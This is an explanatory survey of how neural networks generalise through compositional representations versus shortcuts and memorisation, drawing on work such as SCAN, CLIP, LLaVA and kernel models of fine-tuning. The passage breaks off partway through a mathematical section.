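# Compositional representations and shortcut learning in neural networks: how each generalises

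## What compositional representations and shortcuts are

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples with known answers and changes the weights bit by bit until the outputs match those answers. Usually many settings of the weights fit the training examples equally well, but two such settings can produce different outputs for an input outside the training data.

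A network can get its answers right by using a compositional representation, which encodes the parts of an input separately (colours, shapes, objects, the relations between them) and encodes each part the same way in every combination. It can also use a shortcut, a cue that happened to go with the right answer in the training data. Researchers care about the difference because of a widely held view that compositional representations generalise to new combinations of familiar parts, while shortcuts fail on them.

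### Red circles and blue squares

Suppose a training set contains only red circles, labelled A, and blue squares, labelled B. The pictures vary in size and position. A rule that uses only colour gets every training picture right. So does a rule that uses only shape, and so does a memorised table with one entry for each combination of colour and shape.

| Solution | Red circle (training) | Blue square (training) | Red square (new) | Blue circle (new) |
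|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | A | B | A | B |
| Shape rule | A | B | B | A |
| Memorised table | A | B | no entry | no entry |

All of them score 100% in training, so the training score can't be used to determine which one the network has learned. A red square can distinguish them, because the colour rule labels it A, the shape rule labels it B, and the table has no entry for it.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, call a training set like this one "diagonal". If the rows of a grid are colours and the columns are shapes, the training pictures fill only the diagonal cells. The model's answers on the off-diagonal cells show which rule it learned. To measure this, they compute the model's accuracy over the whole grid twice, once with every cell labelled by colour and once with every cell labelled by shape. A model that follows colour perfectly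 scores 100% on the colour labels and 1/L on the shape labels, where L is the number of values each cue can take. In the two-by-two grid that is 50%, because the labellings agree on the two diagonal cells and conflict on the other two.

The two training combinations are consistent with A meaning either "circle" or "red", so the correct answer for the red square depends on which one the dataset's builders intended. Colour is the shortcut if they intended "circle", and shape is the shortcut if they intended "red".

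### Shortcuts and memorisation

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on "i.i.d. test data" but fails on "o.o.d. tests". Test data are i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") when the examples come from the same source, by the same sampling, as the training examples. Such a test is also called in-distribution. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test draws its examples from conditions that differ systematically from those of training.

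Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by narrowing down the set of all possible rules. Most rules do not fit the training data. Of those that do, some overfit and fail on new data from the same distribution. Shortcuts are the remaining rules that fail out of distribution, where the intended solution still works. Their toy example is a dataset of stars and moons in which the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A network could tell them apart by shape, but also by location or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. No in-distribution test can separate these rules, however large it is. Randomising the size of the objects would reveal a network that counts white pixels, because the count would no longer predict the class.

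In the red-and-blue dataset, an in-distribution test consists of more red circles and blue squares, in new sizes and places. The colour rule passes this test, and so does the memorised table, because every test picture shows a combination already in the table. Ordinary testing can therefore miss memorisation of whole combinations for the same reason that it can miss a shortcut. A network that had stored the exact pixels of each training picture would fail even the in-distribution test, and would count as overfitted.

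The colour rule and the memorised table fail differently on new combinations such as the red square. If shape is the intended rule, the colour rule wrongly labels every red square A and every blue circle B, so its accuracy on these combinations is 0%, compared with 50% for guessing. The table has no entry for them. A real network always outputs something, so one that had only memorised would give answers that depend on accidents such as its starting weights, and its accuracy over many new combinations would be close to chance. Accuracy well below chance is therefore a sign of a shortcut. Accuracy near chance is harder to interpret, because an even mixture of the colour rule and the shape rule also produces it.

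A network can also combine a shortcut with memorisation. If a single red square with label B is added to the training set, the colour rule gets that picture wrong, but the colour rule plus one stored exception gets every training example right. Blue circles would still come out as B. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) formalises this situation with a classifier for cows and camels. Each input has a core feature (the animal), a spurious feature (a background of grass or sand) and example-specific noise. In the paper's illustration, the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of training examples. A model can use the background to classify those and the noise to identify each exception, which gives it a perfect training score without learning anything about the animal. Bayat and colleagues use "memorisation" to mean storing single examples, which is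 narrower than the table of combinations above, but neither gives an answer for a case that was not stored.

### Testing on new combinations

Compositional generalisation is correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero and Barbiero, 2025) describes it as the prediction of unknown combinations of known concepts. The red square qualifies because red things and squares both occur in training. A green triangle would be a different and harder test.

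To measure compositional generalisation, researchers use a compositional split, which divides the data by combination instead of by picture. For example, all red squares go into the test set and none into the training set. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) describes a design that reserves 20% of the combinations of object properties for testing and trains on smaller and smaller subsets of the rest, so the test gets harder while the test items stay the same.

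Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, define the concept space as the set of all possible combinations of concept values. If an input varies in k concepts and each concept has n possible values, the space contains n^k combinations, and the training data covers a subset of them. Two colours and two shapes make four combinations, but ten concepts with ten values each make ten billion, and no dataset covers more than a small fraction of a space that size. The combinations a dataset does cover are not a random sample either. For example, photographs of a cat on a person are much more common than photographs of a person on a cat.

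Splits also differ in how much the training data leaves undetermined. Some require only that every value appear somewhere in training. The diagonal dataset meets this requirement, yet colour and shape are impossible to tell apart in it, so a failure on this kind of split may be due more to the data than to the network. Other splits sample most of the grid.

### Representation and readout

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers, or vector, that its inner layers compute from it. The encoder computes this vector, and the readout, the last step, turns it into an answer. Uselis and colleagues write the encoder as z = f(x) and the readout as h(z) = Wz + b. This readout is linear because it scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the numbers in z plus a constant. The network's answer is the one with the highest score.

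A small code makes this concrete. Let the vector have four places, for red, blue, circle and square, with a 1 wherever the part is present:

- red circle = (1, 0, 1, 0)
- blue square = (0, 1, 0, 1)
- red square = (1, 0, 0, 1)

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) treats such codes as compositionally structured because the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. For example, a red circle shares one part with a red square and none with a blue square.

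A single weighted sum can choose between two labels, with a positive sum meaning A and a negative sum meaning B. Weights of (1, −1, 0, 0) on red, blue, circle and square implement the colour rule and give the red square +1, so it is labelled A. Weights of (0, 0, 1, −1) implement the shape rule and give the red square −1, so it is labelled B. Both sets of weights give +1 for the red circle and −1 for the blue square, which are the two training combinations. Averaging the weights gives (½, −½, ½, −½), which still labels both training combinations correctly but gives the red square 0, a tie between A and B.

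"Compositional" describes how a network encodes its input, and "shortcut" describes the rule it uses to make decisions. A network can have both, because a shortcut can use the same compositional representation as the intended rule.

The memorised table corresponds to a different code, with one place for each conjunction, or specific combination, such as red with circle. The place for "red square" is 0 throughout training, so training never adjusts its weight. Uselis and colleagues restrict themselves to linear readouts for a related reason. A powerful enough readout could memorise the right answer for every distinct vector, so almost any encoder that gave different inputs different vectors would count as compositional.

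### Binding

So far each picture has held one object. Now put a red circle and a blue square in the same picture, and suppose the encoder adds up their codes:

(1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

For a blue circle and a red square the sum is

(0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

The vectors are identical. A readout can correctly detect that the picture contains something red, something blue, a circle and a square, but no readout can determine whether the circle is red, because the vector doesn't contain that information.

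Binding means linking each attribute or role to the right object. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example of a red apple and a green pear, which a plain list of features cannot distinguish from a green apple and a red pear. This is called the "superposition catastrophe". *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2022) describes the same effect using "ghost" objects. When the features of a red square and a blue triangle are all active together, they support a red triangle as strongly as they support either real object. Relations raise the same problem, since "cube behind sphere" and "sphere behind cube" contain the same words.

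Recognising every part is therefore not enough to tell the two-object pictures apart. A model might correctly identify a lone red square, even if it was never trained on one, and still confuse those pictures. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a list of concept values leaves out which attribute belongs to which object, so success on a grid of combinations does not show whether a model binds attributes to the right objects.

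The conjunction code does bind, because its separate places for "red circle" and "blue circle" give the two scenes different vectors. But it doesn't allow reuse, so the network must learn about each conjunction from scratch. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) describes older proposals for keeping both binding and reuse by multiplying the vector for each word with a vector for its role in the phrase, then adding the results. In its full form, this multiplication makes the vectors very long.

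### How a CLIP-type model works

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained it on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying texts.

1. The program takes a batch of N images with their N captions. The image encoder turns each image into a vector, and the text encoder turns each caption into a vector of the same length.
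2. It computes the similarity of every image to every caption (the cosine of the angle between their vectors), which gives a table of N × N scores. N of these belong to real pairs and N² − N to wrong ones.
3. For each image i, the scores s_ij against all captions j, multiplied by a learned scale factor, go into the loss −log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ). This number is small when the image's own caption scores far above the others. The program does the same for each caption against all images and averages the two losses.
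4. It adjusts both encoders to make the average smaller.

Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 image-text pairs, so each step involved about a billion wrong pairings. Still, the only supervision is which text came with which image, as the textbook-style survey *Generative Models* (2026) points out. If a batch contains the caption "a red circle and a blue square" and no caption with the colours swapped, the model can find the match just by recognising the parts.

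To classify a picture, a user writes one prompt for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a circle" and "a photo of a square". The text encoder turns each prompt into a vector, the image encoder does the same for the picture, and the answer is the prompt whose vector is closest to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot use because it needs no training examples for the new task. The prompt vectors are in effect the weights of a linear readout from the image encoder's representation. The training pairs determine whether the vector for "circle" picks out roundness or something else that tended to accompany circles on the internet.

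Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. For a CLIP-type model, it can mean continuing with the same loss on new pairs, as in *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025), which uses artificial diagrams and captions. Changing the image encoder alters the representation, while changing the text encoder alters the readout and leaves the image vectors unchanged. One method that Lewis and colleagues examine adjusts only the input vectors for the relevant adjectives and nouns and keeps all other weights fixed, or "frozen".

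The fine-tuning data may include hard negatives, which are wrong captions that differ from the right one in a single detail. For a picture of a red circle and a blue square, "a blue circle and a red square" is a hard negative. A hard positive is a reworded caption that still describes the picture correctly, such as "a blue square and a red circle".

### How a multimodal language model works

Unlike a CLIP-type model, which can only score texts that someone supplies, a multimodal language model writes its own. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built one such model, LLaVA, from existing parts. Its layout is simple enough to serve as a template.

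LLaVA uses CLIP's vision encoder and takes from it a grid of vectors, one for each patch of the image, rather than a single vector for the whole image. A connecting layer multiplies each patch vector by a matrix W to produce an image token, a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model, Vicuna, takes the image tokens together with the tokens of the user's question and generates its answer one token at a time, each conditioned on the image, the question and the answer so far. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes the later LLaVA-1.5, which has the same design but replaces the single matrix with a small two-layer network.

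The grid can bind features by position. If the patch that covers the circle carries both "red" and "circle", their shared position can link the two, which is not possible in a single summed vector. A given model may not use this link.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages, keeping the vision encoder frozen in both. They first trained only W, on 595,000 captioned images. For the chatbot version, they then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions, answers and descriptions. Further fine-tuning can update all the language model's weights or, as *SVIT* (2023) describes, use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

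The language model also makes shortcuts possible, because it has already learned a great deal from text. Scimeca and colleagues give the example that answering a question about the colour of a banana in a picture hardly requires the picture. Blind evaluation checks for this by asking the same questions with the image removed or replaced by a blank.

The frozen parts of a model limit what fine-tuning can repair. If a frozen vision encoder gives two pictures the same patch vectors, training the connecting layer or the language model cannot teach the model to tell the pictures apart. But if the vectors differ, the later layers can in principle learn to use the difference.

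## The argument that composition generalises and shortcuts do not

Papers on this subject usually give the case for compositional representations in a sentence or two. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Many different functions fit the same training data.
2. Most new inputs are new combinations of parts that already occurred in training.
3. A model that represents the parts and combines them handles these inputs correctly.
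4. A model that relies on a shortcut or a memorised table does not.
5. The training loss, the number that the training algorithm lowers, does not by itself choose between these models.

If all five premises hold, two models with the same perfect training score can behave very differently in use, and a developer who wants the compositional one needs more than a low training loss to get it. Each premise needs some qualification, and premise 3 needs the most.

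### From phrase books to SCAN

The argument predates deep learning. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, then called "connectionist" models, could not be right as a theory of the mind. They contrasted ordinary knowledge of a language with a memorised phrase book. Because the entries in a phrase book are independent of one another, a person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. But a native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" always understands "the girl loves John" too. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, and explained it by supposing that the thoughts expressed by the two sentences consist of the same parts.

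They also discussed an older argument from productivity: a speaker can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, and no finite list could hold them all. But an opponent can deny that human abilities are unlimited, so they relied mainly on systematicity. They were arguing against networks without structured representations, and accepted that a network could implement a system that has them. They also granted that vocabulary works like a phrase book, since knowing the word "cat" doesn't help a speaker understand "deciduous conifer".

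Lake and Baroni (2017) turned this thought experiment into a measurement in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They built SCAN, an artificial language with 13 words and 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example, the correct response to "jump opposite left and walk thrice" is to turn left twice, jump once and walk three times. They tested recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and were then the leading method for machine translation. They trained the networks on some of the commands and tested them on the others. The results depended heavily on which commands they held back.

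| Commands held back for the test | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All compound commands with "turn left" (training includes "turn left" alone) | 90.3% |
| All commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All compound commands with "jump" (training includes "jump" alone) | 1.2% |

The best network in each test had a training accuracy of at least 95%, so the training score gave no warning of the failures.

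In the "jump" test, the networks saw "run", "run twice" and many longer commands with "run", but only ever saw "jump" by itself. They then had to carry out "jump twice". Lake and Baroni looked at the vectors inside one of the trained networks to see why they failed. The vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", with cosines of 0.73 and 0.65 (1 means the same direction). The nearest neighbour of "jump" had a cosine of only 0.15. The network had not encoded "jump" as the same kind of part as the other verbs, so what it had learned about "twice" did not carry over. The networks did better when "turn left" was the command they had seen only by itself, probably because the turning action also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left".

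Accuracy rose gradually as more compound commands with "jump" were added to the training set. With 8 different ones, accuracy on the remaining commands was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. A learner that had extracted a rule for "twice" would need no such examples. There is also some doubt about what a good SCAN score means. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, reversed the task, so that a model had to recover the command from the actions, and found that models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed version.

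Five years after introducing SCAN, Lake and Baroni had a network that passed the "jump" test. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a standard transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on a long series of small tasks, or episodes. In each episode, the network received a few worked examples in an invented language, followed by a new instruction to carry out. The meanings of the words changed from one episode to the next, so memorising them didn't help. To lower its loss, the network had to work out the meanings from the examples and combine them. Lake and Baroni call this method meta-learning for compositionality (MLC).

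Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of task to 25 people, who produced the rule-following answer 80.7% of the time. The best run of their network, trained with meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), got every item right when it gave its top-ranked answer. On SCAN's "jump" test, the error rate was 99.27% for a transformer with ordinary training and 0.22% for MLC. On longer action sequences, MLC's error rate was 100%. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, and that meta-learning alone does not let a standard network generalise beyond them. So a standard network can handle new combinations such as "jump twice", but this one learned to do so by training on the kind of recombination that the test required.

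### Many functions fit, but not all are equally likely

Premise 1 is the least disputed. The red circles and blue squares prove it for a tiny dataset, and the only question is whether larger datasets leave less room for shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that they leave much less. Photographs of cows mostly show grass because cows mostly stand on grass, and a million more photographs would not change that. They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. More scans from the same hospitals would have fitted this rule just as well.

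Still, a network is more likely to learn some of the functions that fit than others, and its architecture affects which. In the stars-and-moons experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel, and it learned to classify by location. They point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have taken this shortcut. Premise 1 is true, but it establishes only which functions are candidates, not which of them a particular network is likely to learn.

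### How new is a new combination?

The argument for premise 2 is based on counting. Ten attributes with ten values each have ten billion combinations but only 100 parts, and ten well-chosen pictures can show every part once. But even 400 million pictures, the size of CLIP's training set, would cover at most 4% of the combinations. Natural language is similar. Lake and Baroni note that the overwhelming majority of sentences occur only once, even in a large body of text.

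A new input can be a weak test of composition if it consists of long phrases that occurred in training. SCAN's random split contained the test command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice", which was not in the training set, but "jump opposite right" and "walk around right thrice" each occurred there 83 times. A network that had memorised these phrases and could join two of them would get the command right without having learned what "opposite" means. This probably explains why the network reached about 54% accuracy after training on only 2% of the commands and about 93% after training on 4%. Even the 2% training set contained every test command without "and" or "after", either alone or as half of a longer command.

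The count also treats all combinations as equally likely, which they aren't. If a few common combinations make up most of what a model sees in use, a table of those combinations will work most of the time. Premise 2 is strongest where unusual cases matter, or where the user chooses the combinations, as when someone gives a robot an instruction nobody anticipated.

### Are separated parts enough?

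Premise 3 has attracted the most research, mainly on disentanglement. A representation is disentangled if separate numbers in it track separate factors of the input, such as colour, shape, size and position. If the premise is right, models with more disentangled representations should do better on new combinations of these factors.

Montero et al. (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this and found that it held only for the easiest cases. They used variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a short vector and rebuild the image from it. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) explains their test conditions. In the easiest one, the training set lacks a single combination of all the factors, such as a red square of one particular size in one particular place. In a harder one, it lacks every combination of some subset of the factors, such as all red squares,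 whatever their size and position. Highly disentangled VAEs succeeded in the easiest condition and failed in the harder ones. Montero et al. got the same outcome when they skipped the compression step and supplied perfectly disentangled vectors by hand. That result is hard to reconcile with premise 3 as it stands, because the representation was sound and the part of the network that had to combine the factors failed.

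Other studies disagree on whether disentangled representations improve compositional generalisation. Lippl and Stachenfeld cite two from 2019, by Esmaeili and colleagues and by van Steenkiste and colleagues, which suggest that they do, and two that suggest otherwise, by Locatello and colleagues (2019) and Schott and colleagues (2022). Schott and colleagues tested 17 learning approaches and found moderate success on some artificial datasets and much less on realistic ones. Locatello and colleagues also proved that no method is guaranteed to learn disentangled representations from unlabelled data unless it makes assumptions about the data or the model.

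Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues say it is still debated whether disentanglement helps models generalise to new combinations, and point out that the Montero experiments covered only unsupervised models and models with a separate "slot" for each object. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship as unclear, and cites later work in which highly disentangled models failed when the factors interacted. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tests. Disentanglement will tend to look helpful in a study that leaves a few scattered combinations out of training, but not in one that leaves out every red square.

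A simpler objection, which needs no experiment, is that the colour rule also works on a code that separates colour from shape perfectly. The separation even makes this shortcut easy to read, because colour has its own places in the vector. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove for a simplified class of models that separating the parts is not sufficient for generalisation.

Premise 3 needs the added condition that the readout uses the relevant parts and combines them correctly. This makes the premise nearly true by definition, because a model that represents the parts and meets this condition will get new combinations right. The open question then becomes whether, and under what conditions, training produces such a readout.

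### When a shortcut or a memorised example works

For shortcuts, premise 4 is also true by definition, since a shortcut is a rule that fails out of distribution. But the definition does not specify which distribution. The rule "grass means cow" works on any new set of photographs in which the cows stand on grass, even if they come from countries missing from the training set, but it fails on photographs of cows on beaches. Whether the rule counts as a shortcut therefore depends on the test. Geirhos and colleagues write that the choice of intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have clear expectations about it. They therefore ask that an out-of-distribution test have a well-defined intended solution as well as a clear shift in the data.

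They also argue that networks with shortcuts do generalise. Image classifiers will label certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty, although they never saw such patterns in training. The classifiers are generalising far out of distribution, but in a way nobody wanted. On their account, a model generalises to new conditions only if the features it uses are still present there. So a compositional model that classifies objects by colour and shape together will have trouble with black-and-white photographs, however well it combines the two.

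A better defence of memorisation, for which Lippl and Stachenfeld cite Feldman (2020), is that it may improve generalisation on long-tailed data, which has a few common types of example and many rare ones. Suppose a collection of bird photographs includes 2,000 rare species, each appearing in one photograph in 10,000, so that together they make up 20% of the collection. A training set of 10,000 photographs will contain one of each rare species on average, and about 63% of these species will appear at least once. A network that treats one-off examples as noise will get nearly all the rare birds wrong. A network that stores them can recognise new photographs of the same species if they look similar enough, which could add up to 13 percentage points to its test accuracy. Some one-off examples will be labelling mistakes, but the network can't distinguish a mistake from a rare species when it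 has only one photograph, so it has to store both.

The gain from memorisation depends on the test containing more birds of the same rare species. Memorising a photograph of a rare bird on a branch does not help a network with a combination it never stored. Lippl and Stachenfeld add, citing other work, that memorisation often makes out-of-distribution performance worse. Premise 4 therefore holds for memorisation on new combinations, which is the case the argument needs. But a network would not necessarily be better off without memorisation. Fodor and Pylyshyn's remark about vocabulary implies this, because someone who never memorises that "cat" refers to cats will have no parts to combine.

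### What decides between the solutions

Two functions that both fit the training data perfectly have equally low loss, so premise 5 is right that the loss alone cannot determine which one a network learns. But Geirhos and colleagues list the architecture, the training data, the form of the loss and the optimisation method as influences on which solution a network learns. The usual classification loss, for example, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. The usual optimisation methods favour simple functions, and a large learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) favours patterns that many examples share. These tendencies will favour the colour rule if colour is easier to detect than shape, but they will favour the intended rule if it is the simpler one.

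*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the role of the data. In its tasks, a transformer receives a string of six letters and a list of functions to apply to it in order, such as "sort the letters", "keep only the vowels" and "move each letter one place along the alphabet". Each function is a module, and a list of modules is a composition. The models train on some compositions and are tested on others. "Direct" models learn only from the final output, while "step-by-step" models also learn from the result after each module. All the models reached 100% training accuracy, and 90–100% on new strings with compositions they had trained on.

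*Composition equivalence* is the first of two conditions that mattered. Two compositions are equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs. The simplest way to produce an equivalent composition is to insert a module that does nothing. If a test composition is equivalent to one from training, the model can reuse the function it already learned without combining anything.

Pruthi and colleagues then used random lookup tables as modules, each of which replaces every letter with another, so that no two compositions were equivalent. Direct models scored exactly 0% on new compositions, even with only two modules, while step-by-step models were almost perfect. Padding the compositions with do-nothing modules made the direct models almost perfect too.

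With the more ordinary string functions, they could vary how many of the test compositions had an equivalent in training. They counted two compositions as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1% of inputs. Direct models scored 4% when no test composition had an equivalent in training and 70% when all did. When they required a match on 95% of inputs instead, direct models scored 84% on the split with no equivalents, because many test compositions still had weaker equivalents in training. Removing only near-duplicates from a benchmark would therefore have made the models appear to compose very well.

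*Module coverage*, the other condition, is about whether each module appears in the same positions, and next to the same neighbours, in training as in the test. If "sort" never comes first in training and often comes first in the test, coverage is poor. For positions, Pruthi and colleagues measure the gap as

D_pos = (1/k) Σ_j D_KL( P_test(T_j) ‖ P_train(T_j) )

where k is the number of positions, P(T_j) gives how often each module appears in position j, and D_KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, which is zero when the two are the same. As this gap grew, accuracy fell steadily for direct and step-by-step models alike, and it fell faster when the data also contained equivalences. SCAN's "jump" test can be read as an extreme case of poor coverage, since in training "jump" had no neighbours at all.

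The results fit premise 5, since models with the same perfect training accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 100% on new compositions. The difference seems to depend on whether a model can fit its training data by learning each composition as a single function. A direct model can, but a step-by-step model also has to produce the result of every module along the way. MLC got compositional behaviour in a similar way, by changing the training task until memorised word meanings no longer fitted it.

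Premise 2 also needs re-examining, because Pruthi and colleagues argue that a test composition should count as unseen only if it does something that no training composition does. When they fine-tuned Llama 3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, to predict the output of computer programs, its accuracy rose substantially if the training set included other programs that did the same job, but barely rose on jobs it had not seen. They interpret this experiment cautiously because they could not control the structure of real programs as they could with their own modules. All their experiments involve steps in a sequence, and other kinds of composition, such as nested structures, may behave differently.

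### Three meanings of "trade-off"

Writers often describe a trade-off between composition and shortcuts. The term "trade-off" can refer to three different situations, and only two of them involve giving something up.

The compositional solution and the shortcut both fit the training data, and training under a single loss ends at one of them or at a mixture. In the red-and-blue dataset, the shape rule and the colour rule have the same training accuracy. Extra data can determine which one the network learns. A few dozen red squares labelled B would cause the colour rule to make many errors, although a network with spare capacity could still memorise those squares as exceptions.

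A model can be so strictly compositional that it can't learn its training data. Suppose the label is A for red circles and blue squares, and B for red squares and blue circles. A linear readout gives weights r, b, c and s to red, blue, circle and square. It adds the weights for an object's colour and shape, and predicts A if the sum is positive and B if it is negative. The A labels require r + c > 0 and b + s > 0, so the four weights must sum to more than zero. The B labels require r + s < 0 and b + c < 0, so the same four weights must sum to less than zero. No weights can meet both requirements, and a constant term doesn't help because it adds the same amount to both totals. A code with a separate feature for each combination of colour and shape can easily fit these labels.

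Lippl and Stachenfeld show that a model which only adds up a value for each part can't learn tasks where one cue determines which other cue matters, or tasks where the model must judge whether two items are equivalent. This is a real drawback, because the extra capacity that lets a network fit such data also lets it memorise. How large the drawback is depends on how narrowly one defines "compositional". Most people would count "if the light is on, go by colour, otherwise go by shape" as a rule about parts and their combination, but no sum of separate values can express it.

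Using a cue that isn't part of the intended solution can raise a model's in-distribution accuracy but lower its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels, and the animal is clearly visible in 80% of photographs. If the model guesses on the rest, it will be right 90% of the time. If the background matches the animal in 90% of photographs, a model that uses the background when the animal is unclear will be right 98% of the time. In a place where the background matches only 10% of the time, that model's accuracy drops to 82%, while the model that ignores backgrounds stays at 90%. Which model is better therefore depends on where it will be used.

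Avoiding shortcuts can reduce accuracy on ordinary test data by varying amounts, and in the 2023 experiments by Lake and Baroni the loss was tiny. On ordinary SCAN test commands, MLC had an error rate of 0.02%, against 0.00% for the transformer with standard training. On ordinary sentences from COGS, a benchmark in which models translate English into logical formulas, the figures were 0.34% and 0.12%. MLC also reduced the error rate on new uses of words in COGS from 6.08% to 0.87%, and on SCAN's "jump" test from 99.27% to 0.22%. But these are artificial languages in which the words fully determine the answer, so a compositional solution can reach 100% accuracy and a shortcut adds no information. When the animal in a photograph is hard to see, the background can add more information, so ignoring it could reduce accuracy more.

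## A mathematical model in which both solutions fit the training data

For most networks, nobody can work out in advance whether training will produce a readout that uses the right parts and combines them correctly. Lippl and Stachenfeld (ICLR 2025) did so for a simplified kind of network. Their model can fit its training data by giving a value to each part, by storing a value for each whole combination, or by a mixture of the two. Their equations show which mixture it learns and what it outputs for new combinations.

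### A fixed representation with a trained readout

The simplified network is a kernel model. It turns each input x into a vector φ(x) by a fixed rule, and training changes only the weights w of a linear readout, f(x) = w·φ(x). The output is a single number, whose sign determines the predicted label in a task with two labels.

If gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, starts from weights of zero, it ends at the solution with the smallest norm, which here means the smallest sum of squared weights. For the red circles and blue squares, the squared weights of the colour rule add up to 2, and so do those of the shape rule. In the average of the two rules, every weight is ½ or −½, and the squares add up to only 1. Gradient descent therefore learns the average, which can't label a red square because the colour and shape weights cancel. The least-norm solution tends to use every feature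 that can help, because splitting a large weight into two smaller ones reduces the sum of squares.

Another way to write the same model is

f(x) = Σ_i a_i K(x, x_i), where K(x, x_i) = φ(x)·φ(x_i)

The kernel K measures the similarity between the input and training example i, and a_i is a number that training assigns to that example. The representation affects the answers only through these similarities, so a few numbers are enough to describe it.

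Ordinary training changes every layer of a network, so a model with a fixed representation might seem to have little to do with real ones. The connection is closest in fine-tuning. If training moves a network's weights θ only slightly from their starting values θ₀, the output changes almost linearly:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) measures how strongly the output responds to each weight. It does not change during fine-tuning, so it serves as φ(x), and the weight changes serve as w. The resulting kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. A pretrained network can often do most of a new task already, so small weight changes may be enough.

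Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, checked this on 14 language tasks with RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, using 16 or 64 training examples per class. Fine-tuning consistently behaved like a kernel model on eight of the tasks and consistently did not on five. It was important to use a meaningful prompt, which turned the task into filling in a missing word, such as "great" or "terrible" after a film review. They set the cut-offs for kernel behaviour by hand. For example, they accepted the linear approximation if it achieved at least half of fine-tuning's improvement.

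Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. On a test of grammatical judgement, a moderate penalty reduced the gap between the fine-tuned model's outputs and the linear approximation from 1.47 to 1.12, while accuracy stayed at about 80%. But on a sentiment task, weak penalties produced a larger gap than no penalty at all. A kernel model therefore describes some fine-tuning runs fairly well, mainly those that barely change the network.

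### On new combinations the model can only add

Lippl and Stachenfeld assume a compositionally structured representation, such as the four-place code. Two inputs with two parts each then have one of three similarities: κ₀ if they share no parts, κ₁ if they share one, and κ₂ if they share both. This assumption rules out any other basis for generalising, as there would be if the vector for orange were close to the vector for red and a model could get an orange circle right only because it resembles a red one. A very wide network with random weights preserves this structure, whatever its depth.

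Their main theorem describes what a kernel model can compute from such a representation. For an input with parts z₁ and z₂, such as a colour and a shape, the output is

- f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂) on training combinations
- f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) on new combinations

Here f₁ gives a value to each colour, f₂ to each shape, and f₁₂ to each conjunction that occurred in training.

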